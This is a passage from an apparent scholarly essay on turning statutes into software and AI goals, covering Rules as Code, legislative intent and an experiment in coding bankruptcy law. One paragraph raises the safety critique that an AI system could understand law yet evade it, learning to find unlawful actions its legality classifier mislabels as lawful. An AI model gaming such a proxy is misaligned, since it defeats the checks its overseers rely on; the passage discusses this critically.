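Drift is harder to recognise, because the scheme is meant to adapt. For example, the algorithm might find that a very strict limit closes the only factory in a town, which reduces both emissions and the cost of compliance to zero. If the formula counts only those two things, this is an excellent result, although the legislature never voted to close the factory. Cuéllar and Huq leave open whether such drift distorts the law or calls for renewed involvement by experts, accountable officials and interest groups. If that involvement is necessary, the law will adapt more slowly and at greater expense than optimists expect,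 because they had hoped to do without much of it.

Cuéllar and Huq propose several safeguards. Lawmakers could write in "tripwires" against excessive uses of government power and require regular audits for bias, with possible repeal of a provision that fails one. A specialised federal agency could test the systems and receive complaints. They expect technical limits and public resistance to restrict the use of such laws for some time. They also note that a self-updating law could prolong the influence of a majority that has since lost power.

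Coglianese and Lehr think the most important regulatory decisions involve too much uncertainty and too many value judgments for anyone to write them as an objective function, so algorithms can inform these decisions but not make them. That would leave algorithms to make the more routine decisions, which can still determine whether someone receives a pension or keeps a licence.

### Learning goals from the law

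John Nay, a fellow at Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, starts from the same difficulty but proposes a different solution. Nobody can state the value of every action in every situation, so a reward function always leaves something out. Legislators and contract drafters have the same problem. Lawyers deal with it through standards such as "reasonable", which people can apply to situations that nobody foresaw.

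Nay therefore wants AI systems to learn from the law what a society values. The legislature would go on making ordinary law without having to write an objective function, and developers would train AI systems on statutes, regulations, court decisions and official guidance. A training example might describe an investment adviser's situation, the choices open to her, what she did, and whether it breached her fiduciary duty to act in her client's interest. After training on many such examples, a system might be able to apply that duty to new cases.

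Nay prefers law to surveys, collections of moral judgments and the developers' own beliefs, because only law has an accepted procedure for combining people's preferences and settling disputes about them. He concedes that law also reflects who has held political power. Training on past decisions creates another problem for fidelity, because the system would learn how courts and agencies have applied a statute, including any habitual departures from what the legislature meant.

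*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* (Nay and Daily, 2022) distinguishes two levels at which a model can learn policy. A model "comprehends" policy if it performs well enough on new examples of the task it was trained for, and "understands" it if it can also handle new kinds of task with little further training. For example, a model trained only on law from before the EU's data protection regulation would show understanding if it could read the regulation and correctly decide whether a company's privacy policy complied with it. Nay and Daily claim only comprehension for their own system, which predicted which bills would help or harm particular companies.

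Critics concerned with AI safety object that a system can understand the law without following it. A tax adviser who knows what parliament wanted may use that knowledge to find a way around it. Nay and Daily judge understanding only by performance on a task, so a model that correctly labels an action unlawful passes their test whatever it does next. Developers could try to address this by penalising every action that the model labels unlawful. But the label would be a proxy for legality, and a capable system might learn to find unlawful actions that the model wrongly labels lawful.

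## The case that law does not survive translation into software

Supporters of coded statutes and supporters of machine-optimised goals both assume that people can restate a law for a computer without losing anything essential. Sceptics deny this for different reasons, which writers often fail to distinguish. Some think that law with a fixed reading is no longer law. Others object to who chooses the reading, or to the lack of any public procedure for choosing it. A more moderate group compares coding with translating a statute into another language. The differences matter because a remedy for one objection can fail to address another. If parliament enacted the code itself, for example, that would answer the objection that programmers had taken over its job, but the code would still fix one reading.

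### Text that stays open to argument

In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) contrasts text-driven law, which people write and argue about in ordinary language, with code-driven law, in which legislatures, agencies or contracting parties express legal norms in computer code. She assumes that the words of a statute do not settle how it applies. Two sides can read a provision differently, each has to give reasons, and an independent court decides the dispute. She regards this process as the core of the rule of law because neither the legislature nor the agency has the last word on what the law means.

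Her other main premise is that programmers have to remove ambiguity before a program can run. Enactment, interpretation and application then happen in "one stroke", and the separate roles of legislature, agency and court merge. She concludes that code-driven law is really public administration or technological management.

The housing benefit for people without a partner illustrates Hildebrandt's concern. Under the regulation, a claimant can tell a tribunal that she and her flatmate do not "treat each other as spouses", and the tribunal has to decide what that phrase means, but under the two-year address rule she could dispute only the register entries. Hildebrandt asks what happens to people who have to describe themselves in terms they do not recognise, or who can appeal only on grounds that the system can handle.

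She also thinks code is hard to adapt to new events. A court can read old words in light of such events, whereas programmers have to foresee them and write a sub-rule for each. If they instead add a general exception for "unreasonable" results, they bring back the vagueness they had removed. In her view, machine learning does not solve the problem. A learned system may pick up new signs of benefit fraud, but someone still has to decide in advance how probable fraud must be before payments stop.

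Defenders of code usually reply that people gain certainty in exchange. Hildebrandt answers that certainty is only one of law's aims. The others, which she takes from the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, are justice and the pursuit of the legislature's policy goals. These aims often conflict, and a system that always put certainty first would stop serving the other two.

Her argument is weaker against a program that applies a statute written in ordinary words, because she accepts that people can still contest its output in court as long as the system is under the rule of law. She expects so many people to challenge wrong classifications that the system loses its efficiency, and fears that legislatures will then restrict appeals. This prediction would prove wrong for any system whose reading of the statute people could easily challenge, provided the agency changed the code when they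 won.

How much automation the objection applies to depends on an older dispute about whether applying a rule always involves choice. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Part II* of a book on algorithms and the state, trace it to the American jurist Roscoe Pound, who attacked "mechanical jurisprudence" more than a century ago. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that a norm supplies only a frame, so every application involves some choice. If he was right, even Norway's rule on seven years' residence loses something when written as code. H. L. A. Hart took the more cautious view that rules deal with the typical cases lawmakers had in mind and call for choice in cases they did not foresee. If Hart was right, the objection applies to goal-oriented provisions and to unusual cases under conditional ones.

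Hart's position fits routine administration better, since few people dispute what "seven years" means. Micklitz and colleagues likewise consider tax and social security rules among the most suitable for algorithms to apply, though they warn that removing all discretion can defeat the purpose of a benefit scheme. Kelsen's view can also be used against the sceptic. If every official who applies a norm has to make a choice, the choices in a program are made at a different time and by different people, and the sceptic has to explain why that matters.

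### From the desk to the design team

One explanation concerns the power of what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Bovens and Zouridis describe how such officials lost their discretion in the Dutch system of student grants. At first, officials judged for themselves whether a student was gifted and poor enough for a grant, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing.

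Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and the agency had to standardise each step it automated. In what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through fixed electronic forms and decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software settles nearly every case, and much of the remaining discretion lies with its designers.

Sceptics argue that nobody gave software designers a mandate to make rules, and that the usual controls do not fit their work. Superiors countersign an official's decisions, lawyers check them, and claimants can object or go to court. These controls all apply to decisions about a particular person. A designer who decides that a stepfather's income counts towards a student's means settles the point for every student before there is any individual decision to check.

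Bovens and Zouridis write that information technology has virtually perfected the implementation of the law, and they propose new institutions to control the designers. They would have little reason to worry about the designers if ministers or parliament had made every important choice and the designers only carried them out. Whether this happened is a question of fact, and the answer may vary. In Poland, the labour ministry itself made many of the choices in a system for profiling jobseekers.

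Conditional provisions also leave gaps for designers to fill, as with the missing definition of a "week". But a designer who picks a seven-day week has far less power than one who decides how heavily to weigh a family's needs. The objection therefore applies to all automation to some degree and is most serious for goal-oriented provisions.

Supporters of automation can reply that officials at the desk were making rules too. Lipsky himself argued that their routines effectively become public policy. Some of the Dutch officials made rules that the legislature had not approved. Some decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

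Busch and Henriksen's *Digital discretion* reviewed 44 articles, published between 1998 and January 2017, on technology that influences or replaces officials' judgement. It suggests that such technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones, but that less is known about whether it changes policy outcomes. The reply shows that the old arrangement was a poor standard of fidelity, but it does not give the software's designers a mandate. A sewing rule written into the software would have reduced the grant of every girl in the country.

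### New policy without the procedure for making it

Under American administrative law, an agency that wants to make a general rule normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments. When it decides an individual case, it has to give the person notice and a chance to be heard. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that automated systems make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards of either procedure.

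Citron, a law professor, claims that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they turn them into code. The changed rule decides many people's cases, so it works as a new policy. But the programmers have no delegated authority to make policy, and neither the public nor elected officials can see what they have done.

Her main evidence comes from Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food assistance for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. A third gave food assistance to college students who worked fewer hours than federal law required. The system made hundreds of thousands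 of wrong decisions, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors.

Most of these provisions were conditional and had a definite answer, so the argument does not depend on vague language and applies to every kind of automation. It is also more modest than Hildebrandt's. Colorado shows that unchecked coding can change the law on a large scale, but a careful team could have coded the same provisions correctly. The argument would not apply to a program that matched the existing rules or whose new rules had gone through the required procedure.

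Where the law is unclear, an agency could also defend its code as an interpretative rule. Citron notes that American agencies may issue such rules, which explain how they read the law, without inviting public comment. But a program may give staff no chance to depart from its reading, as they could from a circular. In 2005, Florida's online application for public assistance had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. Staff could not overrule the omission, because people could apply only through the online system. The choice of boxes on a paper form also fixes a reading of the law, but an applicant can write in the margin.

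Automation may influence policy before anyone writes the code. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Comparing the program with the rules would not reveal this, because the agency never adopted those policies.

### The comparison with legal translation

Countries that legislate in several languages have learned that even an accurate translation requires choices. Swiss federal statutes have equal authority in German, French and Italian. When Virgile Rossel translated the Swiss Civil Code into French in 1907, he cared more about natural French than about copying the German wording, and critics attacked him for it. Later practice moved in his direction. Canada treats its English and French texts as equally authentic, and its legal translators now work as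 co-drafters who may reword a provision as long as they preserve its meaning.

The argument from multilingual legislation is that no two languages match word for word, so a translator has to decide what to preserve. Drafters compare the versions of a law and courts reconcile them, and this work makes the versions equivalent. Programming languages are much further from German than French is, so coders should expect at least as much work when they translate a law into software.

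Coders also have to decide what their version of a law should be faithful to. An Australian statute required an authority on pharmacies to "comply with the relevant guidelines" when making recommendations. "Comply" suggests a binding duty, but "guidelines" suggests advice. A coder who wanted to stay close to the words would keep both terms and leave the user to interpret them. One who wanted to reproduce the legal effect would study the whole Act and its background to work out whether the guidelines were binding. A coder building a compliance tool for pharmacies might treat them as binding because that is safer for the client. Each approach is defensible, but a user who doesn't know which one the coder took can't tell how far to trust the answer.

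This argument would be weaker if evidence showed that coders working separately from the same text regularly produced programs with the same results. The argument also applies to conditional provisions, because an "and" or an "or" can be ambiguous, though a simple calculation needs much less interpretation than a standard such as "reasonable".

This is the sceptical argument that most encourages supporters of Rules as Code, because multilingual legislation works. A legislature could bring in coders while the bill is still a draft, as Canada does with translators. But the comparison fails when the wording is deliberately vague. If parliament chose a vague German word to win a majority, the French translator can look for an equally vague French one, whereas a program that has to issue a decision cannot leave the question open in the same way.

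### Correcting code in court

Courts already correct agencies' guidance, and they can do the same with software. Florida's agency settled a lawsuit over its online form and agreed to let relatives apply. In New York, the menu for food assistance left out a category of abused immigrants who were eligible, and in 2006 a federal court ordered city agencies to fix the system. Such a correction can work better than a ruling against written guidance because, once programmers have made the change properly, it applies to every later claimant, even if staff have not read the judgment.

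The error is hard to bring before a court. According to Citron, some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. An expert could examine the program, but a court might not require this, because American courts apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* and weigh the benefit of extra procedure against its cost.

If an expert would cost $40,000 and the claimant is losing $200 a month, the expense looks absurd in her hearing. The same error might be costing 5,000 people a total of $1 million a month, but the hearing concerns only her. Even publicity may not bring a quick correction. In May 2005, a Denver newspaper reported on a cancer survivor's trouble with Colorado's system, and the state corrected the rule on cancer patients in March 2007.

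Judicial correction is therefore a good answer to the claim that code ends legal argument, but only where claimants can find out which rule the program applied and can afford to challenge it.

### Software that others can overrule

In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), the computer scientist Giovanni Sileno accepts much of Hildebrandt's description of existing systems but treats the problems as gaps in the technology. He assumes that any formal version of the law may be wrong and asks how engineers could build systems that courts and other competent bodies can overrule. He proposes "normware", a level of design alongside hardware and software, made up of directives about how to behave, how to classify things and what to expect. He argues that designers should assume these directives will conflict.

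Sileno distinguishes code-driven components, which do exactly what their instructions specify, from code-guided ones, in which other directives can modify or override an instruction. Suppose a tribunal rules that two flatmates are not a couple. In an ordinary code-driven system, the agency might correct their payments and leave the two-year address rule in place for everyone else. In a code-guided system, the agency could add the ruling as a directive that overrides the address rule, so the ruling would also affect the next pair of flatmates.

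Legal systems have general methods for ranking conflicting norms, such as preferring the more specific or more recent one, and a program can use these too. Other conflicts would go to a person with the authority to settle them. Sileno points out that a system that cannot resolve a conflict is not neutral. If one directive requires an action and another forbids it, doing nothing satisfies the prohibition. A benefits program that stops whenever two rules conflict has temporarily refused the claim.

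Sileno describes his contribution as primarily conceptual, so it is not evidence that an agency could run a benefit this way. People would also still have to do the interpretive work of expressing the tribunal's ruling in a form the system can use, deciding which other flatmates it covers, and writing the rules that rank the directives. Sileno accepts that people may contest the ranking too. His design would still be an improvement if it showed who may override whom, but it would answer the complaint about system-level bureaucrats only if the legislature had assigned those powers.

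Hildebrandt proposes what she calls "legal protection by design". Designers would first consider how a system could affect people's rights, then build in at least an effective appeal, an explanation of the system's logic and a legal justification for each decision. She insists that explaining the software does not justify the decision. An agency can explain that the program counted two people as a couple because they had shared an address for two years. To justify the lower payment, it would have to show why sharing an address means they treat each other as spouses.

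## Is there a legislative intention to be faithful to?

An agency that justifies a decision by pointing to a statute assumes that the statute has a correct reading. Brand's *The Nature of Legislative Intent* recounts that for centuries jurists took this to be the reading the lawmaker intended, even as assemblies replaced monarchs. But a parliament, unlike a monarch, has hundreds of members, some of whom have not read the bill, and many judges and scholars doubt that such a body can intend anything about the questions that reach the courts. Lincoln's Inn's *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2020), a lecture that takes the other side, lists sceptics in Britain, the United States and Australia. If the sceptics are right, there may be no legislative intention for a machine to carry out.

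### Three legislators and three options

Kenneth Shepsle, an American political scientist, put the sceptical case in a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". He described legislative intent as "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression", arguing in part that a majority can have inconsistent preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Lupia and McCubbins quote that description in *Lost in Translation* (2005) in order to rebut it.

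The standard illustration is a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three legislators have to choose a monthly supplement to housing benefit for people who live alone. The options are nothing, 500 kroner and 1,000 kroner.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wants to save money | Nothing | 500 | 1,000 |
| B wants a modest supplement | 500 | 1,000 | Nothing |
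| C thinks 500 is too little to be worth administering | 1,000 | Nothing | 500 |

A and C prefer nothing to 500, A and B prefer 500 to 1,000, and B and C prefer 1,000 to nothing. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the chamber votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair comes first.

| First vote | Second vote | Enacted |
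|---|---|---|
| Nothing beats 500 | 1,000 beats nothing | 1,000 |
| 1,000 beats nothing | 500 beats 1,000 | 500 |
| 500 beats 1,000 | Nothing beats 500 | Nothing |

The legislators hold the same views in every row. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome, so the enacted amount does not reveal what "the majority" wanted.

Shepsle also relied on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible combination of preferences. Lupia and McCubbins answer that the theorem shows only that troublesome combinations exist, not how common they are. Three legislators can rank three options in 216 different combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle like the one above. Real preferences are not random, so these numbers don't tell us how often cycles occur in an actual parliament, but they do show that legislators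 can disagree without creating a cycle.

Cycles also disappear if everyone ranks the options along a single scale. Suppose C now prefers 500 kroner to nothing. Then 500 beats both other options, whatever the order of voting, because it is the first choice of the legislator in the middle. In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (2024), Tan cites Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey's argument that American voting records fit a single liberal-to-conservative scale well enough for this to matter in practice. Lupia and McCubbins add that the classic models let a legislature reopen any decision without effort or risk. Real legislators are short of time and unsure what a change would do, so they often leave a decision alone.

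If the chamber enacts 1,000 kroner, a program can pay 1,000 kroner despite the cycle. The difficulty arises when the statute leaves a question open and someone tries to answer it from the majority's wishes. An older, simpler objection is more serious here. The legal scholar Max Radin, quoted in Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015), wrote in 1930 that several hundred legislators are extremely unlikely to have had the same situation in mind. Even if they had, a silent vote in favour can have hundreds of motives. The case in which no legislator considered the question at all, which Jotwell calls the "no mind" problem, would arise under a monarch too.

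### Intention as a shared plan

Richard Ekins, a law professor at Oxford, agrees that adding up individual members' intentions is hopeless. In his 2012 book, also called *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, he argues that a group instead forms an intention when its members accept a plan and coordinate their actions under it. In *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, Grinsell illustrates this with two people making sausages. One grinds the meat, the other stuffs the casings, and each relies on the other to do their part.

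On this account, legislators share a standing intention that a bill should become law if it wins enough votes. Every member can examine the bill before the final vote. When it passes, its plan becomes the plan of the whole legislature, including members who voted against it or never read it. So if B and C outvote A and enact a payment of 1,000 kroner, A has still taken part in a joint decision to pay that amount. Identifying that decision doesn't require finding a motive that B and C shared.

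Ekins also argues that nobody can understand a text without asking what its author meant. Grinsell's example is a letter of recommendation that reads, in full, "Hubert is always punctual." The words praise Hubert, but an employer will conclude that the writer had nothing better to report. In *Objects of Interpretation*, Ekins describes the American constitution as an intentional act of lawmaking and rejects the idea of a text "floating free in the world". *Beyond Legislative Intent* disputes part of this, arguing that shared norms of language use fix some of what a statute implies, even where the legislature meant to communicate something else.

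Ekins's account has two main difficulties. One is that it describes a well-formed legislature that reasons coherently, and Manning points out that Ekins himself thinks Congress finds this hard because so many people in it can block a bill. The other concerns unforeseen cases, where Ekins wants interpreters to consider the whole context of an Act. Brand finds his examples skilful but thinks any careful lawyer could reach the same results without mentioning intention. If the interpreter works out what a wise legislator would have thought and then attributes it to the legislature, the attribution "does no interpretive work".

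Tan defends the approach that Ekins rejects. On his view, the legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members, such as a majority, intend. Members who have not studied every clause often defer to their party's experts, so the minister's explanation of a bill can count as the majority's intention when the majority votes for the bill on that basis. Tan claims only that such an intention sometimes exists, which is easier to defend but leaves many questions unanswered.

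### Textualists, purposivists and Dworkin

Manning mainly argues that most leading American theories of interpretation do not rely on an actual collective intention. Textualists read a statute as a reasonable person would have read its words. The best-known textualist judge, the late Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, wrote that there is no legislative intent on "99.99 percent" of the interpretive issues that reach the courts. Textualists have a democratic reason for keeping to the words. Legislators bargain over both what a law should achieve and how far it should go, so a judge who extends it to serve its general aim may undo the bargain.

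Purposivists think a judge respects the legislature more by serving the policy behind a statute. Henry Hart (not H. L. A. Hart) and Albert Sacks set out the approach in their 1958 teaching materials. They thought it overwhelmingly likely that the legislature had given no particular thought to the question in any hard case, so judges should presume that it consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" and ask what those purposes require. Stephen Breyer, who retired from the Supreme Court in 2022, was the most prominent recent judge in this tradition.

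The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whose thoughts would count as the intention behind a statute. The candidates include the members who voted against it, the officials who drafted it and the president who signed it. Someone would then have to decide whether to follow the majority, the largest single group or an imaginary average member. Each choice depends on a view of how a legislature ought to work, so Dworkin concluded that its intention cannot be a plain fact. He wanted judges to look for the reading that makes the best sense of the statute within the law as a whole.

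More recently, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. As Manning reports, the staff considered committee reports at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how members understand a bill. A team that writes a specification from the text alone could therefore miss what many members believed they were voting for. Manning replies that members still voted for the text, and that no survey can show how much legal weight the reports deserve. He is right about legal weight, but the finding undermines any claim that code written only from the text captures what members had in mind.

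### A live-in carer

Suppose the Act that B and C passed reads: "A person who lives alone receives a supplement of 1,000 kroner a month." Under another section, children under 18 do not count. The minister told parliament that the supplement was for people with nobody to share the rent. A separate statute is meant to help disabled people receive care at home.

A disabled tenant applies. Her paid carer has moved into the spare room and pays no rent. Nobody involved in the bill thought about live-in carers.

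| Approach | What the system needs to establish | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Textualist | Whether another adult lives in the home | Refuse |
| Purposivist | Whether anyone shares the rent | Pay |
| Dworkin | Which reading fits best with the rest of the law, including the statute on home care | Probably pay |
| Ekins | Which test the legislature chose, given the whole Act | Probably refuse, because it chose residence and made an exception only for children |
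| Tan's majority intention | Whether the majority adopted the minister's explanation, and whether that covers carers | Pay if so, otherwise no answer |

Lawyers in each camp could dispute these results. A textualist might argue, for example, that an employee who sleeps at her workplace does not "live" there. The choice of theory makes no difference to most claims. A widower with nobody else in his flat, for instance, receives the supplement under every theory.

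However, the theories require different data. The textualist's test needs an address register, and the purposivist's needs a record of who pays the rent. Dworkin's test cannot be reduced to a field on a form, so an official would have to apply it. A project team that connects the program to the address register because the register is available has in effect chosen textualism, perhaps without noticing.

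The right choice may differ between countries. Urbina (2026) argues in *The Object of Interpretation* that interpreters may be looking for the meaning of a text, a lawmaking choice, a practice or a wider legal order. Which one depends partly on what the legal system treats as a source of law. Norwegian lawyers would probably give the minister's explanation some weight if it appeared in the preparatory works, whereas Ekins and the textualists distrust such material. A vendor that sold the same benefits software in two countries could therefore be faithful to the statute in one and misread an identically worded statute in the other.

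### Vague by agreement

Nobody thought of the carer, but legislators sometimes leave a question open deliberately. Suppose a parliament of 100 members is debating the same supplement, and they disagree about tenants who rent a room in a shared house. Forty-five members will vote for the supplement only if it covers these tenants, 40 will vote for it only if it excludes them, and 15 oppose any supplement. A bill that expressly includes the tenants fails with 45 votes, and one that expressly excludes them fails with 40. A bill that says "lives alone" without defining the phrase can pass with 85.

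Whether programmers then write a specification that counts room-renters as living alone or one that does not, they put into effect a bill that parliament would have defeated. Searching for the majority's intention does not help, because the majority agreed only on the phrase.

Textualists say this does not trouble them. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* acknowledges that members may hide their intentions, or form none because they are content to leave the matter to the courts, but answers that the result is still a text people can read. This works if the phrase has one best reading. But if both sides accepted it because each could read it their own way, an ordinary reader may well find both readings too. Ekins answers that a legislature should not enact contradictory wording and let the courts pick a winner, which his book calls an "interpretive lottery".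 Grinsell objects that this does not help an interpreter when the legislature has done so anyway.

How a faithful system should treat a deliberately vague word depends on who was supposed to settle its meaning. If the Act lets the minister define "lives alone" by regulation, the minister can decide about shared houses and the programmers can follow the regulation. If members expected tribunals to work out the meaning over time, the agency could send claims from people in shared houses to an official and leave the question open on appeal. If the programmers settle the meaning themselves because the program requires a "yes" or a "no", they make a choice that parliament declined to make and did not delegate to them.

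Legislators sometimes use a vague word even when they agree on what they want. Every member may want officials to pay "reasonable" removal costs because the right amount varies from family to family. In that case the legislature has chosen to let officials fit the amount to each family, and a program that caps every claim at 5,000 kroner departs from that choice.

### Measuring a system against the courts

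A system may be able to be faithful to a statute even if the legislature had no collective intention, because courts decide what statutes require without claiming to read anyone's mind. In 2011 a majority of the High Court of Australia described the legislature's supposed collective mental state as "a fiction which serves no useful purpose", in a passage that Tan quotes. The court still interprets statutes, and its rulings bind the agencies that apply them. In the 2014 lecture *Bending Words*, Robert French, then the court's chief justice, said that the judicial process ultimately determines interpretation when there is a dispute.

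This gives an agency a usable test. Suppose courts have ruled on 50 claims that depended on the meaning of "lives alone". The agency can enter the facts of each claim into its program and compare the results with the courts' rulings. If 46 match, the agency has four errors to investigate. Textualists, purposivists and people who think legislative intention is a myth can all accept this test.

People who believe in legislative intention will add that a court can misread a statute, and an example from Tan suggests how a legislature might respond. Section 51A of Australia's Migration Act describes part of the Act as "an exhaustive statement" of the right to a hearing in relation to "the matters it deals with". In *Saeed* (2010), the High Court relied on how section 51A interacted with section 57 to hold that section 51A did not exclude the hearing rights judges had developed in earlier cases.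 The government disagreed with the result, and in 2014 the minister proposed an amendment to apply the Act's procedures to all visa applications. Parliament changed section 57.

A visa system that treated the statutory list as complete would have conflicted with the 2010 ruling and, on Tan's account of the amendment, matched the law again once parliament passed it. The wording of section 51A stayed the same throughout, so a maintainer who updated each piece of code only when its linked provision changed would have missed both the ruling and the amendment. Courts also generally treat a ruling as stating what the law already was. A new interpretation can therefore show that a system had been making unlawful decisions for years, even if nobody could have found the error by checking the system against the rulings available when it was built.

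The more common problem is that there is no ruling to check against. In *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), the legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes points out that courts do only a small part of interpretation. Most interpreters are government officials and practising lawyers. French likewise accepted that for many members of the public an official's reading is effectively final. The disputes that reach a court are also an unusual sample, since they tend to involve people who can afford to sue, or sums large enough to justify it.

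Automation can raise questions that no court has considered. Barnes and colleagues describe the case of Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer. In 2014 an official typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. The letter stated that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle the debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, and the tax office then claimed roughly A$335,000 more in interest. The statute allowed the office to waive interest, so the dispute was about whether it had decided to. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, accepted the payment as full settlement. But the majority held that the office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

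Before that judgment, a programmer writing a debt-collection system could reasonably have treated such a letter as a decision to waive the interest. To do better, the programmer would have had to predict how judges would interpret the statute. The dispute between textualists, purposivists and the others therefore still matters wherever the courts have not yet ruled. Sometimes there is no right answer to predict. As *Clarifying, Creating, and Changing Meaning in Constitutional Interpretation* puts it, "judicial creativity is inescapable" when a law remains unclear after judges have considered all the admissible evidence of its purpose or intention.

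An agency can still record which parts of its specification follow a court ruling and which rest on its own reading. A high score against decided cases is no evidence that the parts resting on its own reading are faithful to what the legislature intended. For those parts, the agency would need to publish its reasons, make appeals easy and keep enough information about each claim to recalculate it if a court later disagrees.

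## Can statutory words be coded without changing them?

An agency can publish its own readings of a statute only if the people who build its system notice when they are interpreting the law. Many supporters of Rules as Code expect them to interpret very little, at least where a rule is prescriptive, meaning that it tells people exactly what to do. The OECD paper *Cracking the Code* says that such rules "leave little ambiguity about the course of action that must be taken" (quoted in Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, 2024). Researchers have tested this belief by giving several people the same legal text and comparing the programs they wrote.

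### Fifteen teams and three kinds of debt

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Bankruptcy cancels many of a person's debts, but section 523(a) lists some that it does not. The excerpt covered debts for fraud and similar wrongs, domestic support (such as child support and alimony), and education (such as student loans). Educational debts are cancelled only if repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

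Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates who had worked as software engineers, and the law students had some professional legal experience. Each team had up to five hours and could use the internet. The researchers collected over 100 hours of screen recordings and saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds, so they could often trace a mistake to the conversation that caused it.

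Courts agree that the list in the excerpt describes separate types of debt and that each debt has to be considered by itself. Suppose a woman owes $5,000 in restitution for fraud, $3,000 in child support and $40,000 in student loans. The first two debts survive her bankruptcy. The student loans survive too, unless repaying them would cause undue hardship. The other debts have no bearing on that question. A correct tool would advise her on all three debts.

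Only two of the fifteen tools could do this, one from the six teams with a law student and the other from the nine without.

Several teams of computer scientists read the clause on student loans as an exception to the clause on fraud. They concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school, and their tools gave advice on that basis. This "doesn't seem right", said a member of one pair, "but that seems like what it's saying". Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. When a user reported child support, their tools didn't ask about other debts, so the woman in the example would never have learned that she might be able to cancel her student loans.

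The computer scientists relied on the words alone, but even a textualist judge would have doubted that Congress had offered fraudsters a way out through student loans. The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students. They often pasted definitions from law firms' blogs or help pages into their code. One of them searched for "dependents", found material on tax law and stopped there, although bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

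### What happened between the lawyer and the programmer

The law students said nothing false about the law when they discussed it directly, and several explained the structure of the excerpt correctly. But five of their six teams produced a faulty tool. Much of the difficulty arose when they tried to pass on what they understood.

Most of these teams found that spoken instructions didn't work, because the programmer repeated them back wrongly. They wrote the design down instead, usually as an outline of questions with notes on what should follow each answer. Some outlines did not make clear where the questions should stop. Others had no instructions for a person with several types of debt, so the programmer had to guess. One law student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a debt for fraud, so the user was never asked about child support or student loans.

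The programmers then treated the written design as final, even when their partners told them something different. One law student saw that the tool was jumping to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must lie in the outline, and the team made no further changes. The teams also left testing mainly to the programmers, and in three teams the law student took no part in it. In another case, when a test produced an error, the programmer reran the tool with slightly different answers and the error did not reappear. The programmer said the tool worked, and the law student agreed to submit it.

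The successful mixed team returned to the law throughout the session. The law student read aloud from judgments about particular debtors, and the programmer asked questions that led them to change the design. The law student also asked what each of the programmer's files did and ended up writing the instructions as conditional statements, close to real code. Their tool combined separate advice on each debt into one answer. This is similar to the paired method that Catala's designers recommend, though one team is weak evidence for that method. The successful pair of computer scientists had no lawyer, but one of them looked up the section by its number, found an explanation from a consumer law organisation, and talked the other out of a mistaken reading.

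### Stricter than the courts

"Undue hardship" is the vague part of the excerpt, and American courts interpret it in two ways. Most federal circuits apply the *Brunner* test. The debtor must prove that repayment would prevent a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits take a more lenient approach and consider all the circumstances. A faithful tool would therefore need the debtor's location to apply the right test.

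| How the tool treated "undue hardship" | Nine teams without a law student | Six teams with a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that all student debt survives | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user decide | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Applied a stricter version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Told the user to see a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the teams without a law student recognised that "undue hardship" was legally ambiguous. Six of them just asked users whether repayment would cause it. The Nationality Act program did something similar with "good character", but it warned users that the answer depended on that condition. A lawyer could use such a warning, but a debtor without a lawyer can only guess. Three of the teams had found the *Brunner* test during their research and left it out.

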